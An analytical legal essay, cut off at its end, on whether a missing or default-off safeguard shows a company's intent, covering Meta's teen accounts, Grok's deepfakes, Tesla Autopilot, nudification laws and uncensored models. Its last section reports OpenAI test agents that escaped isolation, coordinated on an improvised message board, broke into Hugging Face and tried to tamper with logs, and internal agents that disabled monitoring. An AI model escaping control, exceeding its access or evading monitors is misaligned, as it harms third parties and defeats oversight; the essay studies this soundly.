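2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the device in the way it plans to use the product.

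The reasoning is that a bus company knows its own yard better than a manufacturer does. Scarangella's employer had made the choice for her, and the court accepted that.

Later cases show the limits of the exception. In *Passante v. Agway* (2009), a truck pulled away from a loading dock while a worker was standing on the ramp that bridged the gap. The ramp's manufacturer sold a device to hold trucks in place, but as an option. The same court let the worker's claim go ahead because a jury could find the ramp unreasonably dangerous without the device. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat* (2019), a man died after a small tree came through the open front of a loader he had rented, for which the manufacturer sold an optional door. The court declined to narrow the exception further by excluding all rented equipment, and it ordered a new trial.

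Other states can be stricter. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), a young worker crushed his hand in a punch press sold without a guard. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not escape liability by expecting the buyer to add a guard.

A bank that builds a document-search tool on a cloud provider's AI model might satisfy New York's conditions. Its engineers have read the list of filters, and the model is safe enough without a self-harm filter for many ordinary uses, such as searching contracts. The third condition is doubtful because, although the bank knows its own staff and documents, it can't weigh the risk of going without a filter if only the developer has good figures on how often the model produces harmful output.

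With the companion chatbot, the developer of the underlying model might be able to rely on the exception when the app's seller could not. The developer can point to thousands of safe uses for its model. The seller turned that model into a friend for lonely people and can't make the same argument, because conversations with people in distress are part of the app's normal use.

A teenage user meets almost none of the conditions. He is unlikely to know which safeguards exist, and he can hardly judge how risky a chatbot's response would be in a crisis he hasn't had yet. His parents might be able to, if they know that he has an account and that the controls exist. OpenAI announced parental controls only after the Raines sued, so Adam's parents could not have declined them. Edelson PC describes the controls as optional features that parents must find, understand and activate themselves, and says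 they don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. Insurance Journal, however, reported that parents could receive alerts if OpenAI determined that a teenager might be in distress.

Charging for a safeguard introduces another motive, which is revenue. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for American government agencies. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, the State Department noticed the intrusion in detailed logs that came with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then made more of its logs available to customers at no extra charge. Agencies on cheaper licences may have known that better logs existed, but a budget officer comparing two licences can't easily estimate the chance of a break-in by a foreign intelligence service. The case suggests that customers' ability to spot an intrusion depended on which licence they bought, but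 not that Microsoft wanted them to miss intrusions.

If a seller fails New York's test, a jury may then usually consider whether the product was defective. To prove anything about the seller's state of mind, a claimant would need to show that the seller knew its buyers couldn't make a sensible choice about the safeguard, or knew that hardly any of them would make that choice at all.

### What companies know about defaults

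*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants, provides the best general evidence on how much it matters whether a safeguard starts on or off. Preselecting an option made people more likely to end up with it, with an average effect size of 0.68. An effect that large would raise the share of people who end up with a feature from 10% to about 27%, or from 50% to about 75%. The results varied a good deal, with some studies finding no significant effect and two finding that preselecting an option made people less likely to end up with it.

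Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. That is awkward for a vendor that ships a safeguard switched off, because some customers will conclude that the vendor doesn't think they need it.

Take-up of child-safety tools is often lower still. Naomi Nix reported in *The Washington Post* in January 2024 that by the end of 2022 fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed any settings. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told a Senate committee the same week that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, which would make the share around 2%. By contrast, Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept Instagram's new automatic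 restrictions. Those users needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the default. Even so, only automatic restrictions protect a child whose parents do nothing.

A detector in the companion chatbot would prevent about 20 serious injuries a year among two million subscribers if all of them used it. If the firm puts it in a settings menu and 5% of subscribers turn it on, it will prevent about one. If the firm turns it on for everybody and 5% turn it off, it will prevent about 19. Both figures assume that people who change the setting face an average risk, which may be optimistic, since somebody in despair probably won't look through the settings. A manager who has seen the take-up figures can't honestly treat the optional detector as equivalent to the automatic one.

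Developers know to turn a feature on by default when they want people to use it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about the user for later conversations, was on by default and that Adam left it on. A claimant could ask why OpenAI turned memory on by default but made parental controls optional. One answer is that parental controls need a parent, and the company may not know who that is.

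Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), product liability lawyers writing in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe how such a case might look at trial. In their hypothetical, an app has filters, usage limits and prompts to seek help, but the company switches them all off by default to make signing up easier. The company's own figures show that engagement drops when users can see the guardrails. A vulnerable user then suffers serious harm. Engineers testify that more friction would have meant fewer users, which the lawyers consider technologically rational but ominous in front of a jury. They expect the claimants to tell jurors, "They didn't have to design it this way", and jurors to replace engineering judgement with hindsight.

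They are probably right about juries. But the company's figures would be relevant even without hindsight, because they show what it believed before the injury. A measured fall in engagement also proves less than it seems to, because people leave apps that interrupt them whether or not the interruption is justified.

### Business customers and content filters

In late 2025, Google's guide to the Gemini API, the service through which programmers use its models, listed the adjustable safety filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Those filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Some earlier Gemini models had blocked part of this material unless the customer changed the setting. Google kept separate protections that customers could not switch off, including some against content that endangers children.

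Microsoft's Azure service has its main filters on by default. They block medium- and high-severity content in four categories, including self-harm, in both the user's messages and the model's answers. Microsoft now also turns on the detectors for jailbreaks and protected material by default, which were optional in 2024. If a firm built a companion chatbot on Azure and left every setting alone, it would have a basic self-harm filter, whereas with one of those Gemini models it would have to rely on the model's training and Google's fixed protections unless it switched on a filter or wrote its own.

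The setting does not show that Google cared less about safety. Google may have found that its newer models declined dangerous requests well enough without the filters, and that the filters mostly blocked requests from novelists and doctors. Its customers here are programmers, who are more like the knowledgeable buyer in *Scarangella* than teenagers are. It would be a stronger sign of intent if Google had evidence that many customers were putting chatbots in front of children without ever checking the setting.

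### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to ensure that by default they process only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they store it and who can see it. In particular, personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual does something to allow it.

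Making new social network profiles public by default clearly conflicts with that last requirement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Instagram €405 million in September 2022, partly because children's accounts had been public by default. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that the inquiry concerned old settings it had updated more than a year earlier. The commission fined TikTok €345 million the following year, again partly over public accounts for children.

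Under this rule, the company has to justify the data it exposes, and a regulator doesn't need to prove that anyone wanted strangers to find children. State of mind matters only when the regulator considers a fine. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen that an authority can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

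Article 25(2) applies to personal data, though, and does not create a general duty to ship products with their safeguards on. It could even make a self-harm detector harder to justify, because a detector that reads every message and records who seems suicidal processes very sensitive data. A European companion chatbot firm would have to show that it needed those data to protect its users, and would probably have to delete them quickly.

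### Meta's private accounts for teenagers

Instagram already had a private setting, which stops strangers from seeing a user's posts without permission, when Meta considered making it the default for teenagers. In November 2025, Charlotte Alter reported in *TIME* on a brief, filed by the claimants in a large federal case against social media companies, that quotes internal documents. The claimants allege that Meta's researchers recommended the change around 2019 and that the company asked its growth team to study the effects. They say that by 2020 the team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. According to the claimants, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all supported making teenagers' accounts private by default, but Meta didn't do so that year. They also say Meta knew the change would have eliminated 5.4 million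 unwanted interactions a day.

Meta strongly disagreed with the allegations, saying they relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In 2021, it had started making accounts private by default for new users under 16. In a statement on its later settlement, Meta said it had launched Teen Accounts in 2024 to give teenagers automatic protections and parents more control.

If the claimants' account is accurate, it supplies most of the facts a critic usually has to guess. The safeguard existed, several departments had recommended it, and Meta had estimates of how many unwanted interactions it would prevent and how many teenage users the company would lose. At 5.4 million a day, the default would have prevented about two billion unwanted interactions a year, or roughly 1,300 for each teenage user the growth team expected to lose.

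How bad that ratio is depends on what counts as an unwanted interaction. The total doesn't separate a follow request from a bored stranger from a sexual message sent by an adult. Some teenagers also want a public account to show their drawings or promote a band, so a fall in usage may partly reflect their frustration. But Meta could have let them switch back, so it is still hard to treat the growth estimate as a safety reason for waiting.

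The documents, as the claimants describe them, support the conclusion that Meta knew about the unwanted contact and tolerated it to keep its teenage users, but not that Meta wanted strangers to contact children. The contact was a side effect, in Bentham's terms, because the growth team would presumably have been happy to keep the 1.5 million users without it.

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users (Bloomberg Government, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). Those verdicts concerned the companies' conduct towards young users in general, so they are weak evidence of what jurors thought of any one setting. The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in August, but the company settled less than ten days later (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta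 agreed to pay up to about $18 billion, including under a separate agreement with Texas (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

The settlement is largely about defaults. Teenagers would generally be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and Meta could not drop these restrictions as it could a company policy. The agreement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). News From The States reported that Meta has not admitted wrongdoing. The jury in Oakland never had to decide why teenagers' accounts had stayed public for so long.

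## Marketing and product names as evidence of purpose

A developer's advertisements are among the few statements about its aims that outsiders can read without a court order. In *Grokster*, the pitch to Napster's users was stronger evidence of intent than the missing filter. Other laws also treat a maker's statements as evidence of its purpose, and some use that purpose to determine which rules the product must follow.

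### Three legal tests of purpose

In American law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on how its maker intends it to be used. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), section 801.4 of title 21 of the federal regulations, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Regulators infer that intent from outward evidence, such as advertisements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

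The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reworded its rule on intended use in 2021. Under the old version, a maker's own expressions determined its intent, but now they are only one way of showing it, according to the law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA’s New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021). A company therefore can't escape regulation just by keeping its advertisements vague. The rule also has a limit that resembles footnote 12 of *Grokster*. If a device is lawfully sold for one use, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it for another isn't enough by itself to show that the maker intends the second use.

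If the companion chatbot firm advertised its app as a treatment for depression, the app would probably become a medical device, and the FDA could demand evidence that it worked. If the firm called the same app "a friend who never sleeps", it would probably not count as a medical device unless other evidence suggested that the firm intended a medical use.

Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) thinks it foreseeable that people who feel alienated will turn to chatbots as a psychological outlet. If they do this with an app sold for practising French, it is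 foreseeable misuse, even if the firm did not want it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The third test comes from American copyright law. Section 1201(a)(2) of title 17 bans trade in tools for getting round the digital locks on films, books and other works. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. Its maker designed or produced it primarily to get round such locks.
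2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that.
3. The seller, or someone acting in concert with it, markets the tool for that use with the seller's knowledge.

Under another subsection, makers of consumer electronics don't have to design their products to respond to any particular lock, as long as the products don't otherwise break these rules, so leaving out such a response is not an offence in itself.

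### One photo app under two slogans

Suppose a firm sells an AI app that redraws the clothes in a photograph and has no filter to stop customers from removing the clothes. The firm advertises the same app with the slogan "Try on any outfit" in one country and "See under any outfit" in another. The American tests don't cover such an app, but we can apply their logic by substituting "undressing people" for an unapproved medical use or breaking a lock.

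| Test | "Try on any outfit" | "See under any outfit" |
|---|---|---|
| US intended use | Trying on clothes, unless the design or the way the firm sells it suggests otherwise | Undressing people |
| EU intended purpose | Trying on clothes, with undressing as foreseeable misuse | Undressing people |
| Circumvention test: primary design | Depends mostly on the firm's design records | The same, with the slogan as extra evidence |
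| Circumvention test: other significant uses | Depends on what else the app is good for | The same |
| Circumvention test: marketing | Not met | Met |

The filter is missing in both columns, so its absence can't explain the differences between them. Dull advertising won't protect a firm on the fourth row if its app is bad at everything except undressing people, because the app fails that part of the test under either slogan.

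### Grok and the "spicy" setting

When Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced its chatbot Grok in 2023, it promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a setting called "Spicy". A reporter at The Verge used the setting on a generated picture of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without asking for nudity.

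A much larger scandal followed at the turn of the year, when people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of strangers. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes users turning ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which extrapolated it from a sample. The group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, some of which may not meet the criminal definition.

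X first blamed the users. Its safety account posted that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to send image requests to Grok's account. The British government complained that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service, while X argued that paid accounts made it easier to hold abusers responsible. On 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors produced by Grok. He also said that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

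Grok's new limits often failed. Reuters reported in February that its journalists had asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the subject didn't consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later one. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request. xAI sent Reuters its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

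In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on xAI's platform. This finding is weaker, because old images can stay online after a company has fixed the generator.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and published an update on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission also opened proceedings in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Vergnolle in December still described them as a test of whether the EU could enforce that law.

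Individuals have also taken xAI to court. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued the company in New York in January over sexualised images of her, alleging that Grok was unsafe by design. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making...* (2026).

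### Separating the label from the missing filter

The word "Spicy" on a menu is good evidence that xAI wanted customers who would make sexual pictures, but poor evidence that it wanted pictures of real people, let alone children. Musk's stated rule excluded both. The label also belonged to a setting in Grok Imagine, while the January scandal was mostly about requests to Grok's account on X. A critic who uses the label to explain those images needs evidence that the same people or the same policy were behind both.

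The missing filter supports a different claim, that xAI accepted a danger it knew about. The Verge had publicly reported about five months before the scandal that one of xAI's tools would undress a recognisable woman. After that it would be difficult to argue that nobody had thought of the problem. The rivals' refusals suggest that a filter was feasible, as does X's own announcement of 14 January, although the Reuters tests show that X's filter didn't work very well at first.

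The lack of a filter against sexual deepfakes is stronger evidence that a firm accepted the risk of them if the firm advertises its product for making sexual images. To use invented figures, suppose that among firms that sell an image generator for office presentations, 50% of those that accept the risk have no filter, and 40% of the others don't either, because the problem hasn't occurred to them. The likelihood ratio is only 1.25. Among firms that advertise sexual images, nearly all of those that don't accept the risk will have thought about deepfakes of real people, so the figures might be 80% and 20%, for a ratio of 4.

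### Autopilot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

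Angulo and the Benavides family argued that the name Autopilot, along with Musk's claims for the system, had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. They also complained that Tesla had no safeguard to stop drivers from turning the system on away from motorways, although it had designed the system mainly for motorway use. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors' Super Cruise, which went on sale that year, worked only on mapped motorways. Tesla maintained that drivers remained responsible for deciding where to use Autopilot.

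Tesla blamed McGee for the crash. It pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he had accepted responsibility. The company said no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the collision.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

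The judge let the claim for punitive damages go to trial because a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life, so the verdict shouldn't be read as a finding that Tesla wanted drivers to look away. The name helped the claimants because it made inattention more predictable, and a company that can predict inattention has more reason to guard against it. If Tesla had called the system Lane Helper, the missing limit on where it worked would have been just as dangerous, but the claimants would have had less evidence that Tesla should have expected McGee to take his eyes off the road. Restricting the system to motorways would have kept Autopilot off at that junction, even under the same name. The jury didn't have to say whether the name or the missing limit mattered more to its decision.

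### Laws on tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Legislators who want to ban "nudification" tools, which make fake naked pictures of real people, have to deal with sellers who say their apps are for fun. In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was doing so, rather than what the seller privately thought. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the ministers' explanation to Parliament, describes the clause simply as a ban on nudification tools. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the maximum sentence is three years.

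The slogan "See under any outfit" would probably convince a reasonable person that a tool was meant to create nude images. "Try on any outfit" might not protect the firm if its website showed before-and-after pictures of undressed women. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the person pictured. A missing filter can therefore count as evidence of the tool's purpose and also defeat this defence. But prosecutors still have to show what the tool was for, so a general-purpose image generator with no filter wouldn't automatically be illegal.

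The offence for child abuse images, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72*, is stricter in some ways. It covers possessing a tool as well as making or supplying one, and carries up to five years in prison. It has no defence of reasonable steps, which makes sense because consent can't make such an image lawful. A person who possessed or supplied the tool does have a defence if they prove that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The tool must still be one that somebody made or adapted for creating such images. Ministers had not brought this offence into force by July 2026.

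The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

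The regulation bans a system for a missing safeguard just as it does for a forbidden purpose, and either can lead to fines under the AI Act of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. When a safeguard is missing, the provider's wishes are irrelevant, so the regulation doesn't presume that a careless provider secretly wanted the images. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) summarises the rule as keeping AI systems off the market unless they have adequate safeguards. This is slightly too broad, since a system that can't readily produce such images needs no filter against them.

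The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. For people who use an AI system in their work, the ban still depends on purpose. A designer who uses a badly protected image generator to edit holiday brochures does not violate the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a naked picture.

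Both versions of the photo app are illegal in Europe under this law, but the regulator would prove each case differently. The advertisement might be enough to prove the case against "See under any outfit". The regulator would have to test "Try on any outfit", show that it undresses people repeatedly, and compare its safeguards with the best available. A ruling against this second version would not be evidence that the firm had wanted anyone undressed. Similarly, a regulator who tests Grok today doesn't need to establish what xAI meant by "Spicy".

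The Council, which represents the member states, added the ban in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Commission's original proposal had nothing like it. The digital rights network EDRi called the ban rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and pointed out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions.

In April, before the regulation was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse or jailbreaks. The final version only partly meets that concern. It requires reasonable rather than perfect safeguards, but providers must also allow for foreseeable workarounds and respond to reports of new ones. The hardest case is an open-source developer who has already released the model's files and can't recall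 every copy. Authorities must take the method of release into account, but the regulation leaves them a good deal to decide.

### Exaggeration, marketing departments and "uncensored" models

Advertising can be evidence of a product's purpose even when it exaggerates, because most exaggeration concerns how well the product works. A company that advertises "See under any outfit" may be lying about the quality of its pictures, but it is still telling customers what to use the app for. Vague names are weaker evidence. "Spicy" could mean swearing or flirting, and Tesla could fairly point out that airline pilots are supposed to supervise their autopilots. A court can reduce the vagueness by looking at the sample pictures, the instructions and the audience that the company paid to reach.

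The people who write slogans may also never have met the engineers. An outside agency might invent "See under any outfit" a week before launch, for an app that the engineers had designed as a virtual changing room. The slogan would be almost worthless as evidence of why the engineers left out the filter. It would still show what the company was offering the public, and the American device rule expressly includes statements by a maker's representatives. The managers' later conduct is better evidence. If they saw the campaign, watched customers arrive to undress their classmates and shipped three more updates without a filter, it hardly matters that an agency wrote the slogan.

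"Uncensored" is harder to interpret because it describes the omission itself. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford made uncensored versions of freely available language models by deleting refusals from the examples used to train them. He argued that people should control the models on their own computers and could add whatever safeguards they wanted. He also warned users that the models had no guardrails. A developer who uses the label can't claim to have left out the safeguard by accident, but may sincerely want only to remove needless refusals, such as refusing to help with a murder scene in a novel.

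An outsider can test a developer's claim that it only meant to remove needless refusals by asking the model harmless questions that the original version refused, along with plainly dangerous ones. Grok 4.20's results in *RefusalBench* suggest that a developer can sometimes drop the needless refusals and keep the useful ones, but a small developer may lack the means to separate them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that erasing one pattern of internal activity in 13 open models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. This method costs little and doesn't separate needless refusals from useful ones, so a model that answers everything is only modest evidence that its developer wanted the dangerous answers. The sample conversation on the model's download page may be better evidence. The innocent explanation is believable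 if the sample is about a novelist's murder scene, but a developer that shows working instructions for ransomware is advertising the harmful use.

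## Safeguards switched off for testing

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much harm it could do, which is hard to measure if the model refuses the test tasks. Suppose a model is given 100 hacking tasks, its filters block 90 of them, and it completes five of the other ten. It scores 5%, but it might be able to do little more than that, or it might have completed half of the blocked tasks as well. The developer has to know which, because users find ways around filters, thieves might copy the model, and a more capable model needs stronger protection. Testers therefore often switch the filters off to measure what a model can do, and test the filters separately.

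Testing is probably the most respectable reason a developer can give for omitting a safeguard, but it applies only to safeguards that would distort the measurement. A model without filters is also more dangerous than the version customers use, so the tester has more need of safeguards that don't affect the measurement, such as isolation and monitoring.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted these AI agents to solve each task themselves, but some looked for the answers elsewhere. They got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*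 (2026) gives California's figure of about 700 agents and Hugging Face's finding that they had accessed five customer datasets.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The tests ran without four safeguards that OpenAI used elsewhere:

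- Filters that block dangerous hacking work.
- The standard instructions and surrounding software from its products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. The tests used shorter, generic instructions.
- An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent takes them.
- A reasoning monitor, which reads the text in which a model works through a problem, looks at its actions, and alerts staff to signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI had mostly used such monitoring on its internal coding agents, not on research tests.

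The company did have an isolated test environment, limits on network access and a conventional security tool that watched for suspicious activity.

OpenAI later tested the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than 100-fold. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The reasoning monitor that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

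These findings are unusually helpful to a critic because they come from OpenAI itself, but they have limits. If 10% of runs had compromised infrastructure, a 100-fold cut would still leave 0.1%, or ten in every 10,000. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after studying what the agents had done, so the version available in June might have missed some of those actions.

### Warnings from late May

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent posting on a message board that agents had improvised in a shared service, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, the security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

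The shared service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that time that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The responders had identified it more than a week earlier, but the information seems not to have reached those leaders. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

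Anyone who knows about the break-in will find these signals clearer than they were at the time, as Kamin and Rachlinski's students did with the flood. The alert of 27 June could have looked like another odd result in a test designed to produce them, but an administrator-level compromise is harder to explain that way.

### California's complaint and OpenAI's reply

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant monitoring, then obstructed the state's investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According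 to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's first reply, which came from a spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and had engaged constructively with the state. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the court papers to file a formal response.

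OpenAI is right that it isn't the only developer with this problem. Four days earlier, campaign groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI models had made unauthorised intrusions at several of these companies. But the reply could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the danger before July, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable.

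The figure of 80 should come with dates, because only earlier incidents could have warned OpenAI about what happened in July. The severity of the incidents also matters, since "losing control" might describe anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that attacked a stranger's server.

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape. Ignoring a sign may be reckless, while missing one is at most careless. The state can leave this open for now because a business can break the unfair competition law without intending any harm. Wilfulness does affect the size of the penalty, which is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the maximum would be only $400,000. It could find far more violations by counting misleading statements to customers instead.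 Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, might cost the company more.

### Matching the reason to each safeguard

OpenAI said it ran the tests without filters to measure what the models could do. A critic should ask whether each missing safeguard would have spoiled that measurement.

OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the models' answers to ExploitGym as unsafe, so leaving the filters on would have defeated the purpose of the test. California's allegation that the company "deliberately omits or removes" protections is accurate here, and OpenAI doesn't dispute it, but the omission is weak evidence of whether the company accepted the risk of a break-in.

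The product instructions are a less obvious case. An instruction to be careful might make an agent give up too soon, so a tester who wants to see the most a model can do has some reason to leave it out. But an instruction to attack only the assigned target wouldn't stop the agent from attacking that target. OpenAI could have compared scores on a sample of tasks with and without such an instruction. If it did so before July and the instruction lowered the scores, it has a good answer to the criticism.

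The automatic reviewer might have blocked steps that the agents needed for legitimate attempts. OpenAI could have avoided this by setting the reviewer to flag actions without blocking them, which would have made it another monitor.

The need to measure capability doesn't explain why the reasoning monitor was missing. A monitor only observes, so it doesn't change the model's score unless the model knows about it and behaves differently, and nobody has to tell the model. Developers may reasonably worry that a model will learn to hide its reasoning if they penalise it for what a monitor finds. That is a reason to keep the monitor's findings out of training, but developers can still read them.

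The computing power that monitoring requires is a more plausible explanation. Constantin put OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, a lot for a company short of chips. But OpenAI could have monitored only its most dangerous tests. If cyber tests used 1% of its research computing, monitoring them at that rate would have added about 0.2% to the total. This would have covered the runs that led to the break-in, but not all of the earlier trouble, since agents had started the message board during ordinary training.

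Leaving the monitors off may also have been an oversight. OpenAI had developed its reasoning monitors around its coding agents, and perhaps nobody thought to extend them to research tests. OpenAI describes this history but doesn't explain it. But monitoring models during tests was already a familiar idea. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that groups such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely primarily on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

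A third possibility is that OpenAI doubted the monitors would work. Boone reports that the state pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This would be a weak reason to have left the monitors off in July, because although the agents in the ExploitGym tests sometimes tried to tamper with their own records, OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs the monitors would have read.

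Internal documents that would help decide between these explanations may still exist, because the State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asked OpenAI in August to preserve its documents.

### Other AI tests that reached real systems

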